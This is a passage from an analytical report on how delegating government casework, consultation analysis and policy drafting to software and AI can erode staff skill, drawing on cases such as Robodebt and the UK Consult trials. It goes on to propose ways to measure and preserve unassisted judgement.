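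From 2015 the department automated this work. It took a person's income for the year, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Benefits depend on what someone actually earns in each fortnight, so the method was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly declared no income, but the averaging made it look as if she had concealed A$1,000 a fortnight.

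Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to 526,000 people, according to Information Age. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed about 26 years to review that many cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

Several people inside and outside the department saw the danger. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing, according to Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023). The Canberra Times reported that front-line employees later tried to warn of the problems, and that some told the Royal Commission nobody had taken them seriously. Tribunal members also rejected averaging in many individual appeals, but the scheme continued, as Community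 Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes.

These people had the skill to contest the scheme but not the standing to stop it. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging or mention its legal obstacles. Better-trained caseworkers could not have corrected that omission. The Royal Commission also found that the software's business rules allowed only predefined responses to the data it received, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

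The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. In a settlement approved by the Federal Court in 2021, the government agreed to refund about A$750 million, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 the responsible minister said the government had created thousands of permanent jobs to put people back into human services, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). More staff may improve the service, but hiring them does not show that the department had lost the skill to review a file.

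Some compliance officers may have lost skill during those years, since the software had taken over much of their old work, but nobody tested whether they had. Robodebt shows that an agency can retain people who recognise its errors and still fail to correct those errors for three years.

### Disability care formulas that officials could not explain

In two American states, officials relied on formulas they had apparently never understood. Arkansas provides home care to people with disabilities through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgment to recommend how many hours of care to provide. After that, nurses filled in a questionnaire, and an algorithm assigned each person to a category that determined the hours. Some people with severe disabilities lost much of their care. When they sued, officials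 struggled to explain the results, and the litigation revealed mistakes in how the software handled conditions such as cerebral palsy. In 2018, a state judge ordered the agency to stop using the algorithm.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to reveal it, calling it a trade secret. The people affected sued the state and learned through the lawsuit that the formula's designers had discarded much of their historical data because the records were incomplete or wrong. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's method was too unreliable to be lawful. Calo and Citron draw on cases like this to argue that agencies forfeit their claim to authority when they don't understand their own software.

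Unlike officials who never had the understanding in the first place, Arkansas's nurses had a skill to lose, because they had decided how much care people needed. After 2016 they no longer practised that judgment, and the people who designed the categories gained the power to set hours. The courts had to decide whether the states had treated people lawfully, so they had no reason to test whether the nurses could still do their old job. Most of them probably could have in 2018, since two years is a short time for experienced nurses who were still visiting patients, but someone hired in 2017 would have had less chance to learn how.

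### The four tests

The table applies the four tests of capacity loss to each case.

| Case | Baseline | Decline | Link to delegation | Other explanations excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Partial, from staff's memories of work before 2008 | Yes, staff struggled to do the task in 2015 | Yes, staff describe how they stopped paying attention | Partly. Poor planning and the loss of the key user also contributed |
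| Phoenix, Canada | Yes, 184 employees per advisor | Yes, to about 150, with far fewer advisors | Indirect, through posts cut in expectation of software | No. The pay centre moved and the software was defective |
| EFI, Denmark | Weak, staff collected debts but nobody measured their skill | Probable, since too few staff remained | Indirect, through early staff cuts | No. The debt records were also unreliable |
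| MiDAS, Michigan | None for accuracy | Unknown | Plausible, through staff cuts and automated findings | No |
| Robodebt, Australia | Partial, about 20,000 manual reviews a year | Not shown, and some staff recognised the errors | Not shown | No. The policy was unlawful and managers ignored warnings |
| Disability care, Arkansas and Idaho | Partial, nurses' earlier decisions in Arkansas | Not tested | Plausible for the nurses only | No. Officials had never understood the formulas |

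Only the accounting firm provides good evidence of skill lost through disuse. Phoenix provides better numbers, but they mostly measure the effect of replacing experienced advisors with fewer and newer ones. Both organisations lost capacity as a result of delegation, and either kind of loss matters to an employee waiting for her pay. Regular practice might have preserved the accountants' skill, but it could not have made up for the pay advisors who had left. In Robodebt, even very skilled staff would have needed someone senior to listen to them.

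The table also cannot show how common such losses are, because governments hold inquiries into failures but not into offices that switched off their software and carried on as usual. Nobody knows how many organisations have tried to manage without their systems. If ten are known to have collapsed, that would be a serious problem among 20 attempts but a rare accident among 2,000.

Some losses of skill also go unrecorded. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that companies are reluctant to let researchers study a loss that could damage their reputation, and a loss may stay hidden as long as the software works. The known cases could therefore overstate or understate the danger. Researchers could get a fairer estimate by listing every system that a government retired, or that failed for more than a week, over a given period. They could then find out how each office managed, including those where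 nothing went wrong.

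## Trials and surveys of AI in policy writing and public consultation

Policy officials prepare decisions for ministers and legislatures, and rarely decide individual cases. Most of this work is reading and writing, which large language models do well. Suppose the ministry responsible for the benefits office wants to define "good reason" for missing an assessment. Its officials publish a proposal, read 5,000 responses, summarise the research, draft the rule and write a two-page briefing for the minister. Software could now produce every document in that process.

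### What officials learn from the work

An official who reads the consultation responses may discover that some hospitals do not issue a letter until the day of discharge, so patients could not send proof within the week the proposal allows. When she summarises the research, she learns which studies are weak, and she may remember this when a lobbyist quotes one a year later. To draft the rule, she has to decide whether a "hospital stay" includes day surgery. Before she briefs the minister, she has to work out what an opponent would say and whether the ministry has an answer.

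If the ministry keeps only the documents, the minister may be just as well briefed that week. The loss would appear later, when a member of parliament asks why the rule excludes day surgery and nobody in the ministry has thought about it. But some of this work, such as reading hundreds of copies of the same campaign letter, teaches officials very little, and they can also learn by arguing over a summary they didn't write. The closest evidence comes from the programmers who learned less about a new library when AI wrote their code, but their work was of a different kind.

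### An assistant for 20,000 civil servants

From October to December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches files. Users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). They chose from bands from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts used the middle of each band to calculate the average. Only 7,115 people answered the survey, or 36% of those with a licence. If everyone else had saved nothing, the average would have been about nine minutes. The trial had no comparison group.

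A later survey of the whole civil service suggests that savings of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week, are not yet typical. In Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025*, 22% of staff at the tax and welfare departments said AI saved them an hour or more a week. Both figures could be right, because many of those staff may not have had a tool like Copilot.

Saving time helps deliberation only if officials spend some of that time deliberating. Most Copilot users said they had more time for strategic work, but the Government Digital Service could not establish how they used the time saved. Policy teams found the assistant weak when sources contained conflicting opinions, which is where deliberation matters most. Some users also worried about depending on it for critical thinking. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so they probably handle conflicting opinions better now, but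 this improvement also gives people more reason to depend on them.

The trial did not measure skill, quality of reasoning or staff numbers. In the survey, 63% of users believed their productivity would fall without Copilot, but people would say this about any useful tool. Participants expected to lose access when the trial ended. That would have been a good time to compare a briefing they wrote unaided with one they had written before the trial.

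### Sorting responses to consultations

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials normally read a sample, agree on a list of themes, then go through every response and record which themes it contains. Some departments pay contractors to do this, so even before AI, officials did not always read the responses themselves.

Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, proposes themes from all the responses to a consultation. Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each response. In the evaluations, reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and could change the selection.

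The evaluators scored the tool with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer kept) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns only theme A and the reviewer thinks A and C both apply, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, where an F1 of 1 is a perfect match.

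Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the Consult tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It scored 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test on a disability benefits consultation, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers against each other. The evaluators concluded that it performed at least as well as a human process.

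That conclusion goes too far, because every reviewer started from Consult's suggestions. Suppose two reviewers each change 27% of them, for unrelated reasons. Each matches Consult 73% of the time, but both keep its suggestion in only 53% of cases (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make the same changes, they will match each other less often than they match Consult. A fair test would have some reviewers choose themes without seeing any suggestions.

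Results for responses from an organised campaign also raise the possibility of automation bias. Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 against reviewers in the first round and about 0.86 in the second. Policy staff may have made the themes clearer between rounds, but reviewers may also have become more willing to accept what Consult showed them.

The government's announcement of another trial, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, uses a different comparison that also makes the tool look better. On a consultation for the Independent Water Commission, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult's figure is higher partly because it could match either group. If agreement means choosing identical themes, the figures imply that Consult matched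 a given group between about 60% and 69% of the time on average, which is still above 55%, but by much less.

### What the counts leave out

In a consultation, one response that identifies a legal flaw may deserve more weight than a thousand that repeat a slogan, because responses are not votes. Consult's evaluators mainly checked whether the tool ranked themes in roughly the same order as human reviewers did. For one Scottish question, the evaluation states that the top three themes were unchanged. Both counts did have the same top three, but they differed on which concern was most common. Consult counted 318 mentions of one theme and 277 of another, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

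Rare views are more easily lost. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into "community impact" or drop them. The ranking test in Consult's benefits evaluation could not have detected such a loss, because it excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of responses. The Scottish results suggest that the risk is real, because reviewers marked 793 responses as containing something outside the list of themes and Consult marked only 47. But some of the reviewers' marks were mistakes, and the reviewers later found that Consult's longer first list had covered most of the missing themes.

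The Scottish officials deliberated most when they edited the tool's list of themes. For example, they split a theme about all legally protected groups into separate ones because they knew which distinctions the policy would depend on. They found the editing exhausting and later advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more and change them less. That may be good advice about accuracy, but following it would remove the stage at which officials had to think hardest about what people were telling them.

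The Scottish reviewers still read every response, while those in the benefits evaluation read a sample to help the department decide whether to use Consult on the full set. The median check took 23 seconds in Scotland and 19 in the benefits consultation, which is enough time to read a short answer. Several Scottish officials wanted to stop checking every response. In the water consultation, experts spent 22 hours checking how a tool had sorted tens of thousands of responses. If 22 hours was their combined total, they had less than four seconds per response, so they probably checked a sample.

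Officials seem to gain time for interpretation. One told Makinson and colleagues that the tool let them reach the analysis sooner, and the water commission's staff also read responses from stakeholders in full. But the evaluators did not test whether officials who used the tool understood the public's arguments better or worse than officials who sorted responses by hand. They could have asked both groups, a month later, to state the best objection to the policy and answer it.

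Use of such tools is growing quickly. The guidance page *Consult* (2026) describes a waiting list for the Consult tool and plans to roll it out fully across government in 2027. The Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute. In *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), the housing ministry (MHCLG) describes its pilot, which is meant to give local planners more time for judgement.

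### Drafting regulations with AI

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft within 30 days. He told colleagues that the department wanted rules that were "good enough", and that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft.

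Staff who attended a demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that most of what goes into the preambles of regulatory documents is "word salad". An American agency uses the preamble to explain why it chose a rule and, in the final version, to answer objections from the public. Judges rely on it when they decide whether the agency reasoned properly. The presenter was therefore proposing to automate the part of the document that records the agency's deliberation.

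Faster drafting could still improve a rule, because lawyers who had three complete versions on the first day could spend the next month arguing about which was best. But one employee got the impression that the staff's job would be to proofread, and the department had fewer people to do that. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Like the congressional staff cuts of 1995, these losses came from a political decision, not from software.

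This evidence covers only one department's plans. Four senior technology officials told ProPublica that they knew of no similar plan at other agencies, and ProPublica's report contains no evaluation of the AI drafts. A useful evaluation would have experts check a mix of unlabeled AI and human drafts for errors and unanswered objections, and have the officials responsible for each draft defend it in person.

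### If every department uses the same tool

In an opinion article for Federal News Network, Jonathan Aberman, a company chief executive, argues that AI systems make memos and policy options more like what is typical in their training data. He says agencies would then produce sensible but very similar proposals and be less prepared for problems without precedent, but he offers no data.

The argument is strongest where departments are supposed to check one another. Suppose five departments review a proposal, and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if their mistakes are independent, but could be as high as 20% if they all rely on the same AI summary.

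Departments were never fully independent of one another, since their officials read the same newspapers and often have similar training. An official can also ask a model for the best case against her own proposal, which a busy colleague might not have time to write. Researchers could compare the options in briefings from before and after departments adopted a shared tool, and count how many objections only one department raised.

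### What officials say about losing skill

In August and September 2025, the FDA, a union for British public-service managers and professionals, took part in a survey of 2,067 of its members. Otto and Donaghy (2026) report in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* that 79% were at least "slightly" concerned about AI use in their department, and 49% at least "moderately". These answers cover every kind of worry, including data leaks and discrimination.

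Some members raised deskilling when they explained their concerns in their own words. One feared that AI would take away chances to train junior colleagues, and another that people would not develop the skills for complex tasks. Of the 1,087 who gave explanations, 56% described possible future harm, and 49% of that group mentioned harm to the workforce. Those who mentioned workforce harm, about 300 people or 14% of the full sample, include those who feared losing their jobs. Otto and Donaghy do not give a separate figure for deskilling. The true level of concern may be higher, because people answering an open question do not list everything that worries them.

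The survey also provides little evidence about those with most to lose, because only 69 respondents belonged to the Fast Stream, the civil service's main graduate programme. It mostly records what experienced managers fear for their juniors. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reports that, among workers in general, 35% worried about losing critical skills and 42% about becoming too dependent on AI.

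These surveys recorded perceived losses and tested nobody, so they cannot establish whether any official had become worse at the job. Fear of AI could lead people to exaggerate the problem, but people can also lose skill without noticing, as the accountants did until their software was gone. Only 3% of those who explained their concerns to Otto and Donaghy described harm that had already happened. Most of these examples were mistakes that nobody had checked, including AI-written text that its supposed author had clearly not read in full. Such examples are evidence of carelessness, which may or may not lead to a loss of skill.

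### Jobs and junior staff

It is hard to tell whether AI contributed to job cuts at the Department for Business and Trade. The department had 1,000 Copilot licences in its 2024 trial (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). *DBT’s plans for 1,500 job cuts and office closures dubbed ‘irrational’* (Dunton, 2025) reported that a year later, as budgets tightened, the department planned to shrink from 8,000 staff to 6,500. By July 2026, Civil Service World was calling the restructuring "AI-enabled" in the headline of a comment article, *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026). AI may have made some posts unnecessary, or it may have made a budget cut easier to defend. The second possibility resembles what happened in Canada, where the government cut pay advisors before it knew whether the software could replace them.

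Junior posts matter most for the future supply of skilled officials, because junior staff usually write the first summaries and drafts. British private firms already seem to be hiring fewer beginners. *Why landing first job is getting tougher and more expensive in UK* (Anghel and Stoddart) describes hedge funds that once hired three junior analysts to read company filings and now need one person to oversee an AI model. It also cites a King's College London study in which job cuts at firms with AI-exposed staff fell mostly on junior roles. There seem to be no comparable figures for the civil service, but departments could produce them by publishing the number of junior policy posts each year alongside their use of AI.

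### Can AI help people deliberate?

The best-known evidence that AI can strengthen deliberation comes from the "Habermas Machine". Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a divisive issue, such as immigration or the minimum wage. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it.

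Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms. But the mediators were not professionals, so a trained facilitator might have done better. Participants sent their criticisms to the system instead of debating one another, so nobody had to answer an objection from the person who held it.

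People can agree more without reasoning better, because a vague statement can win wide support by avoiding the hard question. Independent raters did, however, judge the machine's statements to be clear and informative. The experiments measured opinions during and just after the process, and did not test whether people later argued better without the machine.

An earlier experiment came closer to measuring how people argue. Argyle and colleagues, in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested politer or more understanding ways to phrase a message. The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation more highly, and opinions on guns did not change. This improved how people disagreed, but again only while the tool was running.

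Governments have mostly used AI for the simpler task of summarising what large numbers of people write. Weinberg describes how AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, deal with more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg argues that AI could also translate for participants, explain technical documents and let people trace what became of their suggestions. If so, far more people could take part than in an ordinary citizens' assembly, where a few dozen or a few hundred members meet for several days.

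The article argues for these benefits but has no data on participants' reasoning. It also concludes that public bodies lack the staff to choose such tools well or check their summaries. A city with no one able to notice when a summary omits a minority view would have to trust the supplier, so these tools require some of the institutional capacity they are supposed to strengthen.

After the weekend of face-to-face discussion in Dallas, participants' opinions drifted back but some of their political knowledge lasted, which shows why follow-up matters. A similar study of AI mediation could randomly assign groups to an AI mediator, a trained facilitator or no discussion. Some months later, all participants would debate a new issue without help. Raters who did not know which group each participant came from would judge how fairly the participants described the other side and how well they answered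 its best objection.

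## Ways to keep staff able to decide without the system

An agency can keep its staff in practice by having them do some of the work without the automated system. Airlines have the most experience with this because autopilots have done most of their flying for decades. The *Manual Flight Operations* advisory from RASG-PA (2024), an aviation safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight.

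### What airlines do about manual flying

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines on protecting pilots' manual flying skills. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, at times for the whole departure and arrival, and let the captain decide when weather, traffic and fatigue make this safe. Long flights carry extra pilots who may rarely handle the controls, so airlines should give them regular turns. The guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. Because pilots know many of the standard test exercises in advance, it also recommends that examiners add unexpected ones.

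This guidance is advisory, although separate rules require pilots to practise certain manoeuvres, such as stall recovery, by hand in training. In a safety alert, the FAA (2022) also asks airlines to include manual flying in their policies, training and proficiency checks.

Some flying skills need this practice much more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two ever practised with all the main automatic aids off, yet most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, all but one made a significant error. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter lag, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five never compared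 it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure a decline directly. But a 1971 experiment they describe found the same pattern in pilots who had stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills lasted, but they became much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations, which make up almost all of a caseworker's job.

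Practice does not always help. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's refresher training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. A benefits office could make this mistake by giving caseworkers the same ten old claims every year. If all 100 caseworkers spent half a day a month on unfamiliar old claims, that would take 4,800 hours a year, the working time of between two and three people.

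### A random hand-decided share

The office could also withhold the system's output for a random 5% of current claims. It decides about 100,000 claims a year, so its 100 caseworkers would decide 5,000 by hand, or about one each per week. At two hours per claim, this would take 10,000 hours a year, the full working time of five caseworkers. The added work would be less than that, because staff would otherwise have spent time checking the system's output on those claims. A computer should choose the claims, because a manager with a backlog would be tempted to pick easy ones.

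The system can still process these 5,000 claims, as long as nobody sees its answers until the caseworker has decided. The office can then compare the two sets of decisions. Suppose each decision is either to pay or to refuse, and the system and the caseworker disagree on 400 claims. A senior official reads those 400 files without knowing which decision came from the system. She also reads a random 200 of the 4,600 claims on which they agreed, and finds that both were wrong on two of them (1%). The results, which are invented, would look like this:

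| | Claims | System wrong | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 400 | 150 | 250 |
| They agree (estimated from the 200) | 4,600 | 46 | 46 |
| Total | 5,000 | 196 (3.9%) | 296 (5.9%) |

The office now estimates that its system gets about 3,900 claims a year wrong. Appeals and overrides would have revealed only some of these errors. The estimate for shared errors is rough because the office found only two in 200 files. The true number among the 4,600 is probably between about 6 and 164, so the official should read more of those files if she has time.

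The sample can also reveal a pattern. If the system wrongly refuses all 500 claims a year that involve a hospital stay, about 25 will turn up in the sample, and the official will see the same mistake repeatedly. A fault that affects only 20 claims a year would turn up about once, so she could easily miss it.

The sample can measure the skill of the office's staff as a whole, but not of individuals. A caseworker who is right 94% of the time could easily score from 88% to 100% on her 50 claims.

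Claimants might object to a lottery that gives some of them the less accurate decision-maker. The office can meet this objection by settling disagreements before it sends out any decision. If the senior official is right about all 400 disagreements, only the 46 shared errors remain. People in the sample then get more accurate decisions than anyone else, though some wait longer.

Nobody has tested whether a 5% share preserves skill. The simple model of forgetting predicts that only 5% of the skill would remain, which is probably too pessimistic. The FAA's objection to quotas without evidence applies here too, although this quota would still provide useful information about errors even if it did nothing for skill. Agencies can run such a lottery, since Larimer County and Fribourg both withheld a computer's forecast in about half of their cases. The measure would fail if caseworkers consulted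 a chatbot anyway or rushed the manual claims to meet a target.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the output

On the other 95,000 claims, caseworkers could write down their own view before seeing the system's answer. If reading the main documents and noting a decision with a reason took ten minutes per claim, the office would need almost 16,000 more hours of work a year, or the time of about eight caseworkers. It would probably have to limit this step to claims with serious consequences.

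*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested interfaces designed to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by making them wait for it. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with these interfaces found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the interfaces removed only part of the harm. Across all the questions, both groups with AI did about equally well, and better than people without it.

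Participants rated the think-first interfaces as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work were more likely with these interfaces to choose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement (11% against 2%). Others showed no clear gain on this harder measure.

People who judge a case correctly on their own can still switch to a wrong answer after seeing an AI give it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge invented criminal cases. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its answer were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Only 43% of them ended up correct, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could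 be due to chance. A second experiment with 260 people found the same drop in accuracy.

Experts can also be influenced by advice they see after making up their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's estimate about as much weight as their own earlier one, and time pressure increased its influence. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), by contrast, the eight veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first changed only 70 of 10,560 entries after seeing the AI's, and took no longer than the 11 who saw its output from the start. The group that diagnosed first agreed with the AI's warnings less often (65% against 71%), but the two groups' overall accuracy was about the same. The AI was more accurate than either group, so radiologists who ignored it also missed chances to correct their errors.

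Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) also found this trade-off in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a set of experiments that asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. In one experiment, 86 participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they did no better than when they saw the advice immediately. They also got no warning when they and the AI made the same mistake, which happened in about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong.

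These experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they show how people use advice but not whether judging first preserves a skill for years. It plausibly does, since the caseworker has to reason through the claim. To get the full benefit, the office should store her first answer and send disagreements to a third person, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. The office would then also have a record of how often she changed her mind and whether she was right to. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes comparing first and final answers as a standard way to measure reliance on AI.

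For long documents, asking staff a good question may work better than asking them for a first draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining them with questions about what would happen if a step changed was no improvement. Yet participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful than those about assumptions, so an agency that chose its interface by staff preference might choose the wrong one.

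Warnings are even easier to introduce. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that participants in medical decision tasks picked up less of an AI's bias when they were warned. But caseworkers who see the same warning on every claim may soon stop reading it.

### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of roughly 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught the fake item. The extra targets also keep them alert, because people tend to overlook things they almost never see.

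*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners with better scores were also more likely to stop testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But it took about 100 fakes per screener to roughly separate good screeners from poor ones, and about twice as many to get a score reliable enough to affect someone's job.

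A benefits office could plant errors in the recommendations its caseworkers see and count how many they catch. Testing each of its 100 caseworkers 100 times a year would take 10,000 planted errors, or one in every ten claims, so it should measure the office as a whole instead. If it planted 500 errors a year and staff caught 60%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. At 40 minutes per check, this would take about 330 hours a year, plus the time to invent believable mistakes. The software would have to block every decision based on a planted error that staff missed, so that no claimant lost a payment because of a test.

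Screeners' scores rose over the four years, which may mean that they improved or that they had come to recognise the pictures. Some fakes also look artificial. Caseworkers would likewise learn to spot planted errors if they were all wrong dates, so the office should base the planted errors on real mistakes found through appeals and the hand-decided sample. It should also count how often staff reject correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Staff who notice planted errors may still be unable to argue the case, which this method doesn't test.

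### Recruits and rotation

Recruits need a different measure, because they have no existing skill to preserve. The office could have them decide claims by hand for their first six months, under a supervisor who reads their reasons. If 15 recruits arrive each year and each decides ten claims a week, they would decide 3,900 claims in those six months. If each recruit needs three hours of supervision a week, supervision would take about 1,200 hours.

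Counting these claims towards the office's 5,000 manual decisions would save money, but the sample would then mostly measure beginners' performance, and experienced staff would get little practice.

Experienced caseworkers could take turns on a team that decides difficult claims, handles internal reviews and tests software updates. Several people would then share the knowledge that the accounting firm lost when its "key user" left. But people who rotate too often may not master the work, and Pollitt counted rapid turnover among the causes of lost institutional memory.

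There is little direct evidence for either measure. Šucha (2026) argues in the politics magazine Social Europe that AI most easily replaces the junior posts in which people learn judgement, but offers no data on apprenticeships. An agency with several offices could test one of the measures cheaply. Recruits in half the offices would start with six months of manual work, while those in the other half would use the software from the first day. Two years later, both groups would decide the same past claims without the software.

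### Decisions reserved for people

An agency can also exclude some decisions from automation. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "non-delegable core" of such decisions. Its argument concerns accountability, so a human must remain answerable for them however capable the software becomes.

In science advice to governments, Šucha would let AI screen sources or make forecasts that people check against events each day. AI should not draft the options in a minister's briefing, Šucha argues, because the wording affects which policies seem possible and no later event proves a draft wrong. Šucha wants institutions to decide in advance which kinds of work AI may do, since otherwise the boundary will shift one case at a time without anyone choosing to move it.

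Reserving decisions for officials preserves their skill only if they work through each file before seeing any of the software's output. An official who signs a refusal after reading only the software's draft can be fully answerable for it without having practised making the decision, and laws that require human review can allow the same thing. If the benefits office reserved 3,000 serious refusals a year in this way, the work would take 6,000 hours, or three caseworkers.

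The office would also have to leave some ordinary claims for caseworkers to decide. Bainbridge's warning about automation in industrial plants applies here, because a caseworker who sees only the hardest cases may never learn what a normal one looks like.

### A dependency index

Šucha also proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can do without AI and track the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance. Šucha calls this gap a dependency index and says almost no institution records it. The usual measures, such as the number of cases decided, can stay high for years while skill declines, because the software keeps output up.

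The benefits office could measure the index with old claims for which a panel of experts has agreed on the right answer. Each year, every caseworker would decide and defend ten claims with the system and ten others without it. A computer would assign the claims at random so neither set was easier. For the second set, caseworkers would also have to work without chatbots and summarising tools, since Šucha's concern is the combined effect of many ordinary systems. At two hours a claim, the test would take at most 4,000 hours a year.

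The gap alone can mislead. Suppose staff decide 92% of claims correctly with the system and 84% without it, an index of 8 points.

| Invented result | With the system | Without it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 92% | 84% | 8 |
| Later, if only the software improves | 96% | 84% | 12 |
| Later, if staff lose skill and the software also gets worse | 84% | 76% | 8 |

The index rises in the second row although nobody has lost any skill, and stays the same in the third although staff have lost a lot. The office should therefore publish the unassisted score as well. With 1,000 unassisted decisions a year, a fall of less than about three points could be chance. The office should also report recruits separately and keep some of the test claims secret so it can reuse them.

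Pilots do little flying by hand, and many of the pilots Casner studied struggled to navigate, so Šucha is too generous in presenting aviation as an industry that learned this lesson and keeps its pilots flying by hand. With an index, an agency could at least tell whether its own practice was working.

### Which skills can lapse

Preserving every skill would waste money and sometimes harm claimants. If software calculates payments more accurately than people, nobody benefits when caseworkers do the sums by hand.

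An office can decide which skills to keep by imagining that the system has made a mistake in a particular part of the work. If staff without the skill could still notice the mistake, prove it with evidence from outside the system, and correct it before it did serious harm, the office can let the skill lapse.

| Skill | Could staff without it catch and correct an error? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a claimant's income | Yes, with a calculator | No |
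| Remembering payment rates | Yes, from the published rates | No |
| Knowing which period the law uses to assess income | No, the sums would look right | Yes |
| Reading a hospital letter against the dates in the file | No, if the system's summary left the letter out | Yes |
| Judging whether someone had a "good reason" | No, they could not say what the right answer was | Yes |

Robodebt illustrates the difference between the first row and the third, because the software did its sums correctly but used the wrong period.

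The skills that staff need to keep will change as technology improves. A second AI model, built by another company and working from the original file, could already catch many mistakes. Staff could then let more skills lapse, but someone would still have to decide which system was right when the two disagreed.

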